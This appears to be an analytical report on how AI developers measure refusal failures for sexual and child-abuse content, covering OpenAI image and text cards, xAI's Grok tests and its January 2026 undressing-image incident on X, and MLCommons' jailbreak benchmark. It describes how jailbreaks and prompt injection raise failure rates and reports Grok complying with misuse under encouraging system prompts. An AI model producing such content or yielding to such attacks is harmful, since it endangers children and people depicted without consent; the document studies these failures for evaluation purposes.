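Thinking mode generated violating images less than a third as often as standard mode, but the final failure rate on this test was almost the same because the checks missed a larger share of them. The checks missed 3.9% of violating images in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Violating images that got past the checks made up 0.84% of all images in thinking mode. With the standard-mode miss rate, they would have made up about 0.26%.

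This is probably because thinking mode turned the obvious requests into safe ones, leaving subtler cases that are also harder for the checks to catch, though its pictures may be harder to judge for some other reason. Either way, a developer can't work out an overall failure rate by multiplying its filters' miss rate on one model by the failure rate of another. OpenAI also ran the same prompts more than once, so the 58 misses may come from fewer than 58 prompts, which makes the 0.84% less certain than it looks.

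### Images 2.5 and sexual content

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, alongside Images 2.0. It sorted the test prompts by outcome: the system produced a safe image, blocked the request or its result, or showed a violating image. The system's failure rate is the share of all prompts for which it showed a violating image.

| Category and model | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
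|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All categories, Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual, Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one in the share of violating images shown, overall or in any category, although the new models look safer. It doesn't publish the number of prompts, but the nine percentages for sexual content all fit a set of 193, with one violating image shown for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0 (a multiple of 193 would also fit). One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.9%.

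The failure rate for Images 2.0 also differs between the two cards, at 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. It had kept improving its policies and monitoring model, and the prompts or the grader may also have changed. Sunburst, the new generator, would seem worse than Images 2.0 if its 1.09% were compared with the April figure, but the side-by-side test suggests that it is at least as good.

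Safety in the sexual category depends unusually heavily on blocking. Sunburst produced a safe image for about one sexual prompt in ten, compared with nearly nine in ten for hate. Some of the blocked prompts may never have reached the generator, so the figures don't establish how often it would have complied without the filters. But the filters seem to provide most of the protection, and someone running a downloaded generator at home doesn't have them.

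The 0.52% isn't a failure rate for CSAM, because OpenAI's sexual category isn't specific to children. OpenAI's checks may be stricter where a child is involved, but CSAM is also harder to detect, since this requires determining whether the person in a picture is a child as well as whether the picture is sexual. OpenAI says it ran several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors" but gives no results. The law may be part of the reason, because a test that got past the generator's protections could create illegal material.

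Neither image card reports how often the filters block legitimate requests overall. The share of prompts blocked doesn't measure this, because OpenAI designed every prompt to produce violations.

### Hard prompts and real traffic

OpenAI warns in both image cards that its figures don't show how often such prompts arise in ordinary use. It designed every test prompt to break the rules, and most users never send prompts like these.

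For text, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimates how often disallowed sexual content would appear in ordinary traffic. In a "deployment simulation", OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each, and labeled the results with an automated system. OpenAI predicted that 0.07% of Sol's responses would contain such content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's hard test prompts, Sol failed 5.2% of the time in the sexual category, about 74 times the predicted rate.

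The 0.07% figure covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and an offender may well opt out. OpenAI left out conversations that included images, so the simulation can't supply the data missing from the image cards. OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and requests for CSAM are presumably among the rarest.

### Text results for minors

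Unlike the image cards, OpenAI's language-model cards have a category for sexual content involving minors. The table gives failure rates calculated from the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the models' August updates. A response counts as a failure if it contains anything OpenAI's policy disallows.

| Model | Failure rate, sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 12.8% |
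| GPT-5.5 Instant | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.4% |

OpenAI switched off its system-level safeguards for this test, so some of the failures would not have reached a user of ChatGPT. The image figures describe the generator with its filters on. Sol's 7.8% and Sunburst's 0.52% are therefore not directly comparable. Sol's figure covers text responses about sexual content involving minors, without system-level safeguards, while Sunburst's covers images with sexual content in general, with filters on.

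OpenAI built its test from difficult conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well, so even a good model will have a high failure rate on it. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI's models are worse than Anthropic's, which failed on about 0.1% or fewer of single child-safety requests.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the August version of Sol and the June update it replaced. It doesn't report a significance test against the May update, which failed only 0.9% of the time, or give sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether its models have got worse since then. The July version of Sol failed 2.7% of the time, but OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards, and it ran the August tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting.

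OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across the company's safety evaluations. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse than its predecessor on sexual content involving minors, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI again ran the tests without system-level safeguards. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the system card gives no failure rate for child sexual content under those attacks.

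OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) shows how much outer layers of protection can change the failure rate for text on another subject, biological weapons. On a hard set of prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant alone failed 51.9% of the time. Automated monitors reduced this to 7.7%, missing about 15% of the model's failures. GPT-5.5 Thinking alone failed 18.7% of the time, but the monitors missed about 27% of its failures, leaving a rate of 5.1%. The result for thinking mode in Images 2.0 was similar, as the safer generator's remaining failures were also harder to catch.

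OpenAI ran the combined biology test because GPT-5.5 Instant had done worse than earlier models when tested without the monitors. GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 19.0% of the prompts about sexual content involving minors, compared with 15.5% for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI gives no result for that category with the monitors on.

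## xAI's Grok: near-zero published rates and a public failure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot and has published failure rates of 0% to 7% on its main refusal tests since late 2025. Around the new year of 2026, users of Musk's social network X got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. The published rates may all have been accurate, because xAI measured them on text answers and the failure came through an image feature.

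### The refusal tables

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August and named CSAM among the requests that the model should refuse, alongside those about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. xAI reused that card's refusal test for xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April.

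The test is an internal set of several thousand single requests that break xAI's policy, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A separate model grades whether Grok assisted or refused. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that a mistake in its settings had limited earlier tests to the English prompts, so its figures for older models cover only English.

xAI also tested Grok with internal jailbreak templates, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt. It doesn't disclose how many templates or attempts it used. The table shows the share of requests that Grok answered.

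| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreak in user message | Jailbreak in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | 0% | 2% | 0% |

xAI rounded to the nearest percentage point, so up to 14 failures in 3,000 requests would appear as 0% in this table. The figures also combine every harm in xAI's policy, with no separate result for CSAM.

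xAI reported child safety separately in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, and again in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August. The child-safety test is an internal set of multi-turn conversations about the most severe category of requests. The general test covers the same six languages as before, with requests whose harmful purpose ranges from obvious to well hidden. xAI doesn't give the size of either.

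| Share of prohibited requests answered | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General refusals | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Child safety | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | – | 1.0% |

xAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with none of the harmful or borderline child-safety prompts, so the zero is not a rounded figure. Without the number of conversations, readers can't put an upper limit on the true compliance rate.

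xAI says it ran its weapons tests on Grok 4.5 with all safeguards enabled, but it doesn't say whether its CSAM filter was running in the child-safety test. It is therefore also unclear whether the zero rate describes the model alone or the model with the filter. xAI mentions using benign prompts to guard against over-refusal but publishes no over-refusal rate for child safety.

The jailbreak results cover all harms together, so neither card contains a child-safety rate under jailbreak. The results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Grok 4.6 did much better than Grok 4.5 on xAI's own standard set but worse on StrongREJECT, a published test suite. A rate of 0.04% on the standard set requires at least about 2,200 attempts.

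### Why jailbreaks seemed to make Grok 4.1 safer

Grok 4.1's failure rate fell when testers added a jailbreak, from 7% to 2% in the reasoning version and from 5% to 0% in the non-reasoning version. Jailbreaks are meant to get past refusals, so you would expect the rate to rise. xAI doesn't explain the drop, and the explanations below are conjecture.

The most likely explanation is that the rates have different denominators. xAI says the jailbreak test measures whether attacks make the model answer requests "it previously would have refused", so the test may have included only requests that Grok had refused when asked directly. Out of 1,000 direct requests, the reasoning version would answer 70 and refuse 930. If jailbreaks then worked on 2% of the 930, they would produce about 19 more answers. Trying every request both ways would therefore produce about 89 answers, a failure rate of 8.9%.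 On this reading, the jailbreaks made Grok less safe, as one would expect, but the table's jailbreak rate leaves out the requests that Grok answered without one.

Grok may also have learned to treat a jailbreak as a warning sign. xAI trains it to refuse requests that show clear intent to break the law, and a familiar jailbreak template can show that intent more clearly than an ambiguous question. If xAI's safety training included templates like those in the test, Grok would do well on them but might do much worse on a new one.

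A filter that recognised known attacks seems a less likely explanation for this pattern. xAI describes the results as those of the "underlying model", which suggests that no filter was running. The filters it did test showed the opposite pattern, missing more requests that contained a prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions) than direct requests. The miss rate rose from 3% to 20% for restricted biology and from 0% to 12% for chemistry. xAI also had a filter for CSAM, but published no miss rate for it.

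Language could also explain some of the difference. The direct test covers six languages, and xAI doesn't say whether the jailbreak test does. If the templates were only in English and Grok refuses more reliably in English, the jailbreak rate would be lower for a reason unrelated to the attacks. Jailbreaks can also garble a model's answers, and the grader may have marked garbled answers as harmless.

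Later results give little evidence that Grok resists jailbreaks better than plain requests. Grok 4.20 showed the usual pattern, failing slightly more often when the jailbreak was in the user's message. Grok 4.6 failed on 0.93% of general requests, 0.04% of standard jailbreaks and 3.9% of StrongREJECT attempts. These tests use different requests, so the differences between their rates don't measure the effect of a jailbreak.

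A separate audit in the Grok 4.20 card suggests that the refusal test was too easy. xAI used an automated tool that builds detailed scenarios from handwritten outlines and pressures the model to misbehave. Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of the chat scenarios and Grok 4.20 in 14%, compared with 5% to 7% and 0%, respectively, in the refusal test. In scenarios where Grok 4.20 acted as an agent, its rate rose from 18% to 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. Its refusal table, however, shows 0% for jailbreaks in the system prompt. The audit covers misuse in general, so its figures aren't CSAM failure rates either, but they show how much a "near-zero" rate can depend on testing with a single request.

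### The images on X

X users can tag Grok's account in a reply, and Grok responds in public. In June or July 2025, users began using the account to undress people in photographs, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews technology for families. The practice became a trend in December. Users asked in ordinary language for a sexualised version of a real person's picture, and Grok posted the result on X. Most of the people depicted were women and girls, and some were children.

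Nobody has published a count of all the images that would let outsiders calculate a failure rate. The available estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,700 an hour (Bloomberg) | Sexually suggestive or undressing images in early January, all ages | Doesn't separate children from adults |
| 2% appearing to be 18 or younger (AI Forensics) | A study based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, from 25 December to 1 January | A model judged age from appearance |
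| At least 23,000 (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | Images described as CSAM | Depends on the group's definition and method |

Common Sense Media cites the Bloomberg figure as a number of images in one place and as a number of requests in another. A count of images would be a count of failures, at least where the policy prohibited the images, but a count of requests could include an unknown share that Grok refused.

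A study by the research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the material it examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Researcher Paul Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to judge age. The 2% classed as "18 or younger" can't be read as the share of images that were CSAM, because Gemini can misclassify a young adult as a child or the reverse, the group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and minimal clothing isn't always sexual.

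*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure of 23,000 and calls the images CSAM, but doesn't explain how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, identified them. A rough calculation suggests the number is at least plausible. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have made about 161,000 a day. 2% of those is about 3,200, so reaching 23,000 would take roughly a week. This calculation combines figures from different days with different definitions, so it supports only the order of magnitude.

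### xAI's account and its critics'

According to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, X said in January that it removes illegal content, suspends the accounts responsible and cooperates with the authorities. It also said that people who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences. X and xAI blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking" of Grok. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

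On 9 January the company limited image generation to paying subscribers, and by 15 January it had restricted the Grok account's ability to edit pictures of real people. Common Sense Media tested Grok with a free account on 15 January and found that it would still make revealing deepfakes fairly easily. Common Sense Media doesn't report a failure rate or the number of attempts, so its tests show that the restrictions could fail but not how often.

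xAI is right that users asked for the images, and those who asked for sexualised pictures of children bear responsibility for that. But every refusal failure begins with a user's request, and developers train models to refuse because they expect some users to ask. The "adversarial hacking" explanation would matter more if most users had needed elaborate jailbreaks. Common Sense Media's account suggests that they didn't, and its testers avoided sophisticated attacks. Some users did find ways round the restrictions after X introduced them, so jailbreaking probably explains part of the later failure.

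Critics particularly objected to the paywall. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that charging for a feature that had enabled illegal material, instead of removing the feature, was "a business model". A paywall can reduce the number of users and make them easier to identify, which may deter some offenders, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse.

Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. As evidence, she cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the final quarter. She also cites allegations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and lacked guardrails that are standard in the industry. The allegations remain unproven. If the report is right, the small team would help explain the failure, but it is weak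 evidence of xAI's motive.

### Investigations and outcomes

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The investigation examines whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images spreading on its network, and whether it removed them quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

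The investigation covers X but not the creation of illegal images on Grok's own website and app. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can regulate material that users share with each other or find through a search, such as Grok's public posts on X. It generally can't regulate an image that a chatbot makes privately for one person, except to require age checks if the image is pornographic.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a problem with children's access to pornography, which wasn't directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom had made no findings about the images by then, and planned another update before the end of the year. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining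 whether they used personal data lawfully and had adequate safeguards against harmful edited images.

The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, which was still pending in early December. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, in December 2025, before the Grok case. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only one later fine under that law, against the shopping site Temu. California's attorney general also opened an investigation in January, and some governments blocked Grok.

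The clearest legal consequence so far is an EU ban, which took effect in December 2026, on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it hadn't finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. Both laws could be useful, since the Act requires large platforms to manage risks, while the ban applies to the tools themselves.

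### What the earlier tests could not have shown

xAI published the Grok 4.1 card on 17 November 2025, a few weeks before the images became a trend. Its refusal test covered text answers to single requests. Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown whether Grok would edit a photograph of a child, because xAI never asked it to do so in that test.

A safeguard for image editing also has to check the photograph and the instruction together, as OpenAI's does for Images 2.5. When Grok 4.20 runs on X or Grok's website, its text model can call a separate image generator, Grok Imagine. That gives the system at least two chances to refuse, when the text model decides whether to call the generator and when the generator receives the request. Testing the text model's written answers doesn't measure refusals at either point.

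The overall failure rate also combines several kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how often a model fails to refuse CSAM requests. Suppose that 150 of 3,000 test requests, or 5%, concern CSAM. A model could have an overall failure rate of 5% if it refused all 150 and failed on other subjects, or if it answered all 150 and refused everything else. Grok 4.1's published rates of 5% and 7% can't rule out the second case, though there is no reason to think it occurred.

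The definition of a failure may also have mattered. xAI's policy centres on requests with a clear intent to break the law, and the law on sexualised images varies. In Britain, possessing an intimate image of a child was already illegal at the time of the incident, but making one of an adult without consent became a crime only afterwards, on 6 February 2026. A grader applying xAI's policy might therefore have accepted some of the edited pictures of adults that caused the outrage. Grok's account on X also had weaker content rules than the app, according to Common Sense Media. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its "production system prompt" but doesn't say which product the prompt came from.

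xAI and X overlooked this product in their risk assessments too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, concentrates on malicious use and loss of control. In it, xAI argues that reports from outsiders are less useful for AI services than for social networks, where more of the activity is public. That is reasonable for a private chatbot, but Grok was posting its images on a social network, where anyone could see and report them.

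The Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its service each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. X classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk that its controls could manage, and its discussion of protecting minors dealt mainly with their access to the platform. She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The Commission has to decide whether she is right about the law. Neither xAI's published refusal tests of a text model nor X's reports on its social network covered an image editor that posted to that network.

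The law discourages US developers from trying to generate CSAM in a test, which may partly explain why xAI published no such result. xAI could still have tested Grok on photographs of consenting adults to see whether it would undress them. That test would not have measured the failure rate for children, but it could have revealed much of the problem before the feature was released.

### What the later cards changed

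Grok 4.20's card was the first of the four to appear after the incident, and its refusal section changed little. xAI reused the old text test and reported no separate child-safety result. It acknowledged that Grok could generate images on X and its own website, but published no image tests. Outside evaluators tested an early version of the model, focusing on catastrophic risks.

The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are better in several respects. They report child safety separately, so good results on other harms can't mask CSAM failures, and they include multi-turn conversations, which give the model more chances to fail. xAI says that its output-safety tests for Grok 4.5 include "multimodal content", meaning that some prompts contain pictures. The Grok 4.6 card separates jailbreak results by type of attack, which revealed the deterioration on StrongREJECT that an average could have hidden.

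These tests still measure text. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 can examine pictures, but they answer in words. Neither model was available on X or in the consumer apps when xAI published its card, though xAI promises in both cards to release the model there later. The released version may have a different system prompt, different filters and access to an image generator, so xAI would need to repeat the child-safety test on the finished product and test image editing separately. In the four cards, xAI gives no failure rate for the feature that caused the scandal, before or after the January 2026 restrictions.

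## A public benchmark run with and without jailbreaks

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each test their own models with their own requests, so their failure rates can't be compared. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, gives many developers' models the same test. Its AILuminate benchmark treats child sexual exploitation as a separate category, and a draft version repeats the test with jailbreaks. The draft therefore reports failure rates for child sexual exploitation both with and without jailbreaks, a pair of figures that none of the three companies publishes.

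### How AILuminate works

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the benchmark, which tests general-purpose chatbots in 12 hazard categories. These include child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes, sexual content, violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. Judging by its name, the child category is closer to CSAE than to CSAM alone. Each trial is one written prompt and one written response, so the benchmark can't detect the gradual failures that Anthropic found in longer conversations.

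MLCommons has about 24,000 prompts for each language. It publishes half of them for developers to practise on and keeps the other half hidden for the official test, so that developers can't train their models on it. Some prompts imitate an unsophisticated user, and others imitate someone who knows the subject and asks explicitly.

An ensemble of language models fine-tuned to judge safety marks each response as violating or non-violating. People check a small sample of the verdicts. A harmless answer counts as non-violating even without an explicit refusal, so the share of violating responses is a refusal failure rate. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to miss few violating responses, which usually means it flags more harmless ones by mistake.

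The share of violating responses then determines a grade:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's rate |

The reference system is one or more ordinary models that MLCommons picks for comparison. Only "Excellent" is tied to a fixed failure rate. The other grades depend on how a model compares with the reference system, which may itself fail often. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the boundaries between the lower grades in the jailbreak version as 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that the reference system failed about 15.4% of the time. A model graded "Good" could have given a violating response to more than one prompt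 in five.

An overall grade can also hide failures on child exploitation. If the official test divides its 12,000 prompts equally among the hazards, 1,000 of them concern child exploitation. A model could fail 11 of those, a rate of 1.1%, and still be "Excellent" overall if it handled everything else safely. MLCommons guards against this by grading each hazard separately. But 1,000 prompts are too few to establish that a model deserves "Excellent" for child exploitation. Even if it failed none of them, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

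### The same prompts under attack

Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced the jailbreak version, v0.5, in *AILuminate Security* (October 2025). They sent 1,200 of the practice prompts to each of 39 text models, then sent the same models versions of every prompt altered with each of a set of known jailbreak tactics. One grader marked all the responses. The tactics are numbered up to 19, which would mean about 22,800 altered prompts for each model.

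The headline result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe share on ordinary prompts − safe share under jailbreak

A model that responds safely to 80% of ordinary prompts and 60% of altered ones has a resilience gap of 20 percentage points. The gap also equals the failure rate under jailbreak minus the ordinary failure rate.

All 39 models scored lower under attack than on ordinary prompts. The attacks lowered the grades of 35 models, 29 of them by one level and six by two. The other four kept their grades because each grade covers a wide range of scores.

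Goel and colleagues publish the safe share for each hazard, averaged over all 39 models. The table converts some of these into failure rates.

| Hazard | Failures, ordinary prompts | Failures, jailbreak | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.67% | 40.85% | 18.18 |
| Sex-related crimes | 18.08% | 38.07% | 19.99 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.08% | 41.33% | 15.25 |
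| Hate | 11.10% | 36.81% | 25.71 |
| Sexual content | 40.72% | 47.13% | 6.41 |
| All 12 hazards | 20.11% | 39.93% | 19.81 |

On these figures, jailbreaks raised the average failure rate for child exploitation from about 23% to about 41%. The grader made many mistakes, so the true rates may differ.

The gap for child exploitation was the third smallest of the 12, but the models already had their fourth-highest failure rate there on ordinary prompts, so the small gap doesn't show that they protected children unusually well. Sexual content is the extreme case, with a gap of only six points because the models failed on four in ten prompts even without a jailbreak. A model that complied with every request would have a gap of zero. A developer who wants to set a limit before release should therefore set it on the failure rate under jailbreak, and use the gap to judge how much of that rate the attacks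 caused.

The benchmark also averages over all its tactics, while an attacker could use only the ones that work best. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics had a large effect, while the weakest had almost none. Suppose that two of 19 tactics raise a model's failure rate from 20% to 80% and the other 17 change nothing. The average failure rate under jailbreak is then about 26%, and the resilience gap is about six points, but an attacker who knows which tactics work can get the model to fail 80% of the time. Adding more ineffective tactics to the benchmark would make the same model look more resilient.

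The most effective jailbreak tactic also differs from model to model. All but one of the tactics cut at least one model's share of safe responses by more than 30 points, and all but one also seem to have made at least one model safer. (The paper's text has this reversed, but the positive changes it cites are improvements.) A drop in failure rate under jailbreak, like Grok 4.1's, is therefore less surprising with a few attack templates than it would be with a broad set.

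Goel and colleagues say their grades don't measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. This matters especially for CSAM, because a single success can produce material that people keep sharing.

### Why a jailbreak raises the failure rate

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails for two reasons.

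One explanation is that a model's training goals can conflict. Developers train it to be helpful and follow instructions, and also to refuse harmful requests. For most requests, the helpful answer is also safe. When a request is prohibited, the goals conflict, and safety training is supposed to make the model refuse. But the model has no separate rule that always puts refusal first. It learned both tendencies from examples, and the whole input affects which is stronger. A jailbreak can make the model more likely to comply without changing the substance of the request.

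The other is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. A model learns to understand language from an enormous body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand requests in some forms that those examples never included. If refusal doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar form, the model answers a request that it would have declined in plain words.

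The results by hazard are consistent with this account. Neither cause is specific to a subject, so jailbreaks should weaken refusals in every category, and the fall in 11 of the 12 was within six points of the average. This is weak evidence, because a grader that marked altered prompts more harshly would produce the same pattern.

Tests that OpenAI (2025) ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, illustrate this better. In some cases the models resisted an altered request apparently because they didn't understand it, not because they recognised it as harmful. This resistance may not last, since a more capable successor might understand the same request and would then need safety training that covered it.

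The two causes also call for different remedies. A developer can add known jailbreaks to the safety training, which should help with those jailbreaks and perhaps with similar ones, but no one can list every form a request might take. A developer can instead train the model to give refusal more priority whenever a subject is sensitive, but the model will then refuse more harmless requests too. Goel and colleagues adopt a definition from a draft international standard, under which developers can't prevent jailbreaks entirely and can only make them rarer and less harmful. If so, a developer can't rely on refusal alone and also needs safeguards outside the model that don't fail for the same reasons.

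### How grader errors distort a low rate

Suppose a model gives prohibited content in 10 of 10,000 responses, a true failure rate of 0.1%. A grader catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,990 harmless responses, which is about 50. The tester counts 59 failures and reports a rate of 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

In general, if p is the true failure rate, m the share of real failures that the grader misses, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags:

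reported rate = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

When p is small, the second term dominates, because nearly all the responses are harmless and each could trigger a false alarm. False alarms on 0.1% of harmless responses would be enough to keep a perfect model from getting AILuminate's "Excellent" grade. When p is large, missed failures matter more, so the grader in the example would report a true rate of 40% as about 36%.

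False alarms can also make a large deterioration look small. If a jailbreak raised the true failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the same grader would report a rise from 0.59% to about 1.4%, so a tenfold increase would look like little more than a doubling. The reported difference between the rates would be much closer to the truth, at 0.81 percentage points instead of 0.9, because most of the false alarms appear in both figures and cancel out. Defining the resilience gap by subtraction therefore has an advantage, provided that the grader makes errors at the same rates in both halves of the test.

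When the failure rate is low, people can correct much of the grader's error with little work. In the example, someone who read the 59 flagged responses would find that only 9 were real failures, and could report a failure rate of 0.09%. The tenth failure is harder to find because it is among the 9,941 responses the grader passed. A tester can estimate how many failures the grader missed by checking a random sample of those responses, but the sample has to be large when failures are this rare.

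### Grader errors in the OpenAI–Anthropic tests

Grader errors can change a comparison between companies as well as a single rate. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered subjects such as flattery, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, the suite on which Grok 4.6 later did worse than its predecessor.

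OpenAI chose 60 prohibited questions, made about 20 variations of each, and had an automated grader score how harmful the responses were. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the responses marked as failures and concluded that most of the apparent difference came from the grader.

The grader typically made mistakes when a model declined indirectly or steered the user towards something legitimate, and it recognised blunt refusals more reliably. It also marked down some responses that seemed to go along with a request but contained only safe and lawful information. These errors affected every model in the test but were more common for the two Claude models. A grader that makes more errors on one company's style of refusal will rank that company's models too low, however many prompts are tested.

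The choice of metric may have made this worse. OpenAI reported how well each model resisted the tenth of attempts that the grader scored as most harmful. A harmless response wrongly scored as very harmful could land in that tenth, so the metric would tend to include the grader's worst false alarms. Focusing on the worst cases makes sense for safety, but those cases also most need human review.

Manual review cast doubt on a small difference, but a large one remained. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, were still clearly easier to jailbreak than the other models even after OpenAI allowed for some grading errors. OpenAI gives no overall error rate for its grader, so readers can't work out how large a difference must be to be credible.

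Child-safety tests are exposed to the same error, since a good response there often steers the user towards help instead of flatly refusing.

### How much of the resilience gap is real?

For the jailbreak version of AILuminate, MLCommons replaced its ensemble with a single language model that grades from written instructions. The ensemble was designed for tests in which most responses are safe, and some of its component models couldn't process the longer prompts. Goel and colleagues tested the replacement on 921 items with known answers, after applying all the attack tactics to them. The replacement missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones.

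One rejected candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless responses but missed 84.8% of violations. Another missed only 11.4% of violations but wrongly flagged 75.9% of harmless responses. MLCommons considers missed violations the more serious error. That is reasonable when a person will check each flagged response, but it raises the reported rate when nobody does. In the benchmark's FAQ, MLCommons calls the error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

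With a false alarm rate of 29.7%, a model that never failed would have a reported failure rate of 29.7% and a grade of "Fair". The reported rate for child exploitation on ordinary prompts was only 22.67%, which would imply a true failure rate below zero if both measured error rates applied to those responses. The grader must therefore have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than it did in the check.

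A related result makes this plausible. Goel and colleagues used the same underlying grader, with different instructions, for a smaller version of the benchmark that includes pictures. When they checked it on unaltered prompts, it wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless responses. Those responses were probably easier to grade because the prompts all followed one of two simple templates, so the figure doesn't apply directly here.

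If the grader raises more false alarms on altered prompts than on ordinary ones, the errors no longer cancel, and part of the resilience gap comes from the grader. Rearranging the formula above gives the true failure rate:

p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

Correcting for the grader's measured errors lowers the jailbreak rate for child exploitation from the reported 40.85% to about 21%. No one has published the grader's false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts, so the table shows how the true rate for those prompts depends on it, assuming the grader still misses 17.1% of violations.

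| Assumed false alarms, ordinary prompts | True failures, ordinary prompts | True failures, jailbreak | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 21% | 4 |
| 15% | 11% | 21% | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 21% | 17 |
| 22.67% | 0% | 21% | 21 |

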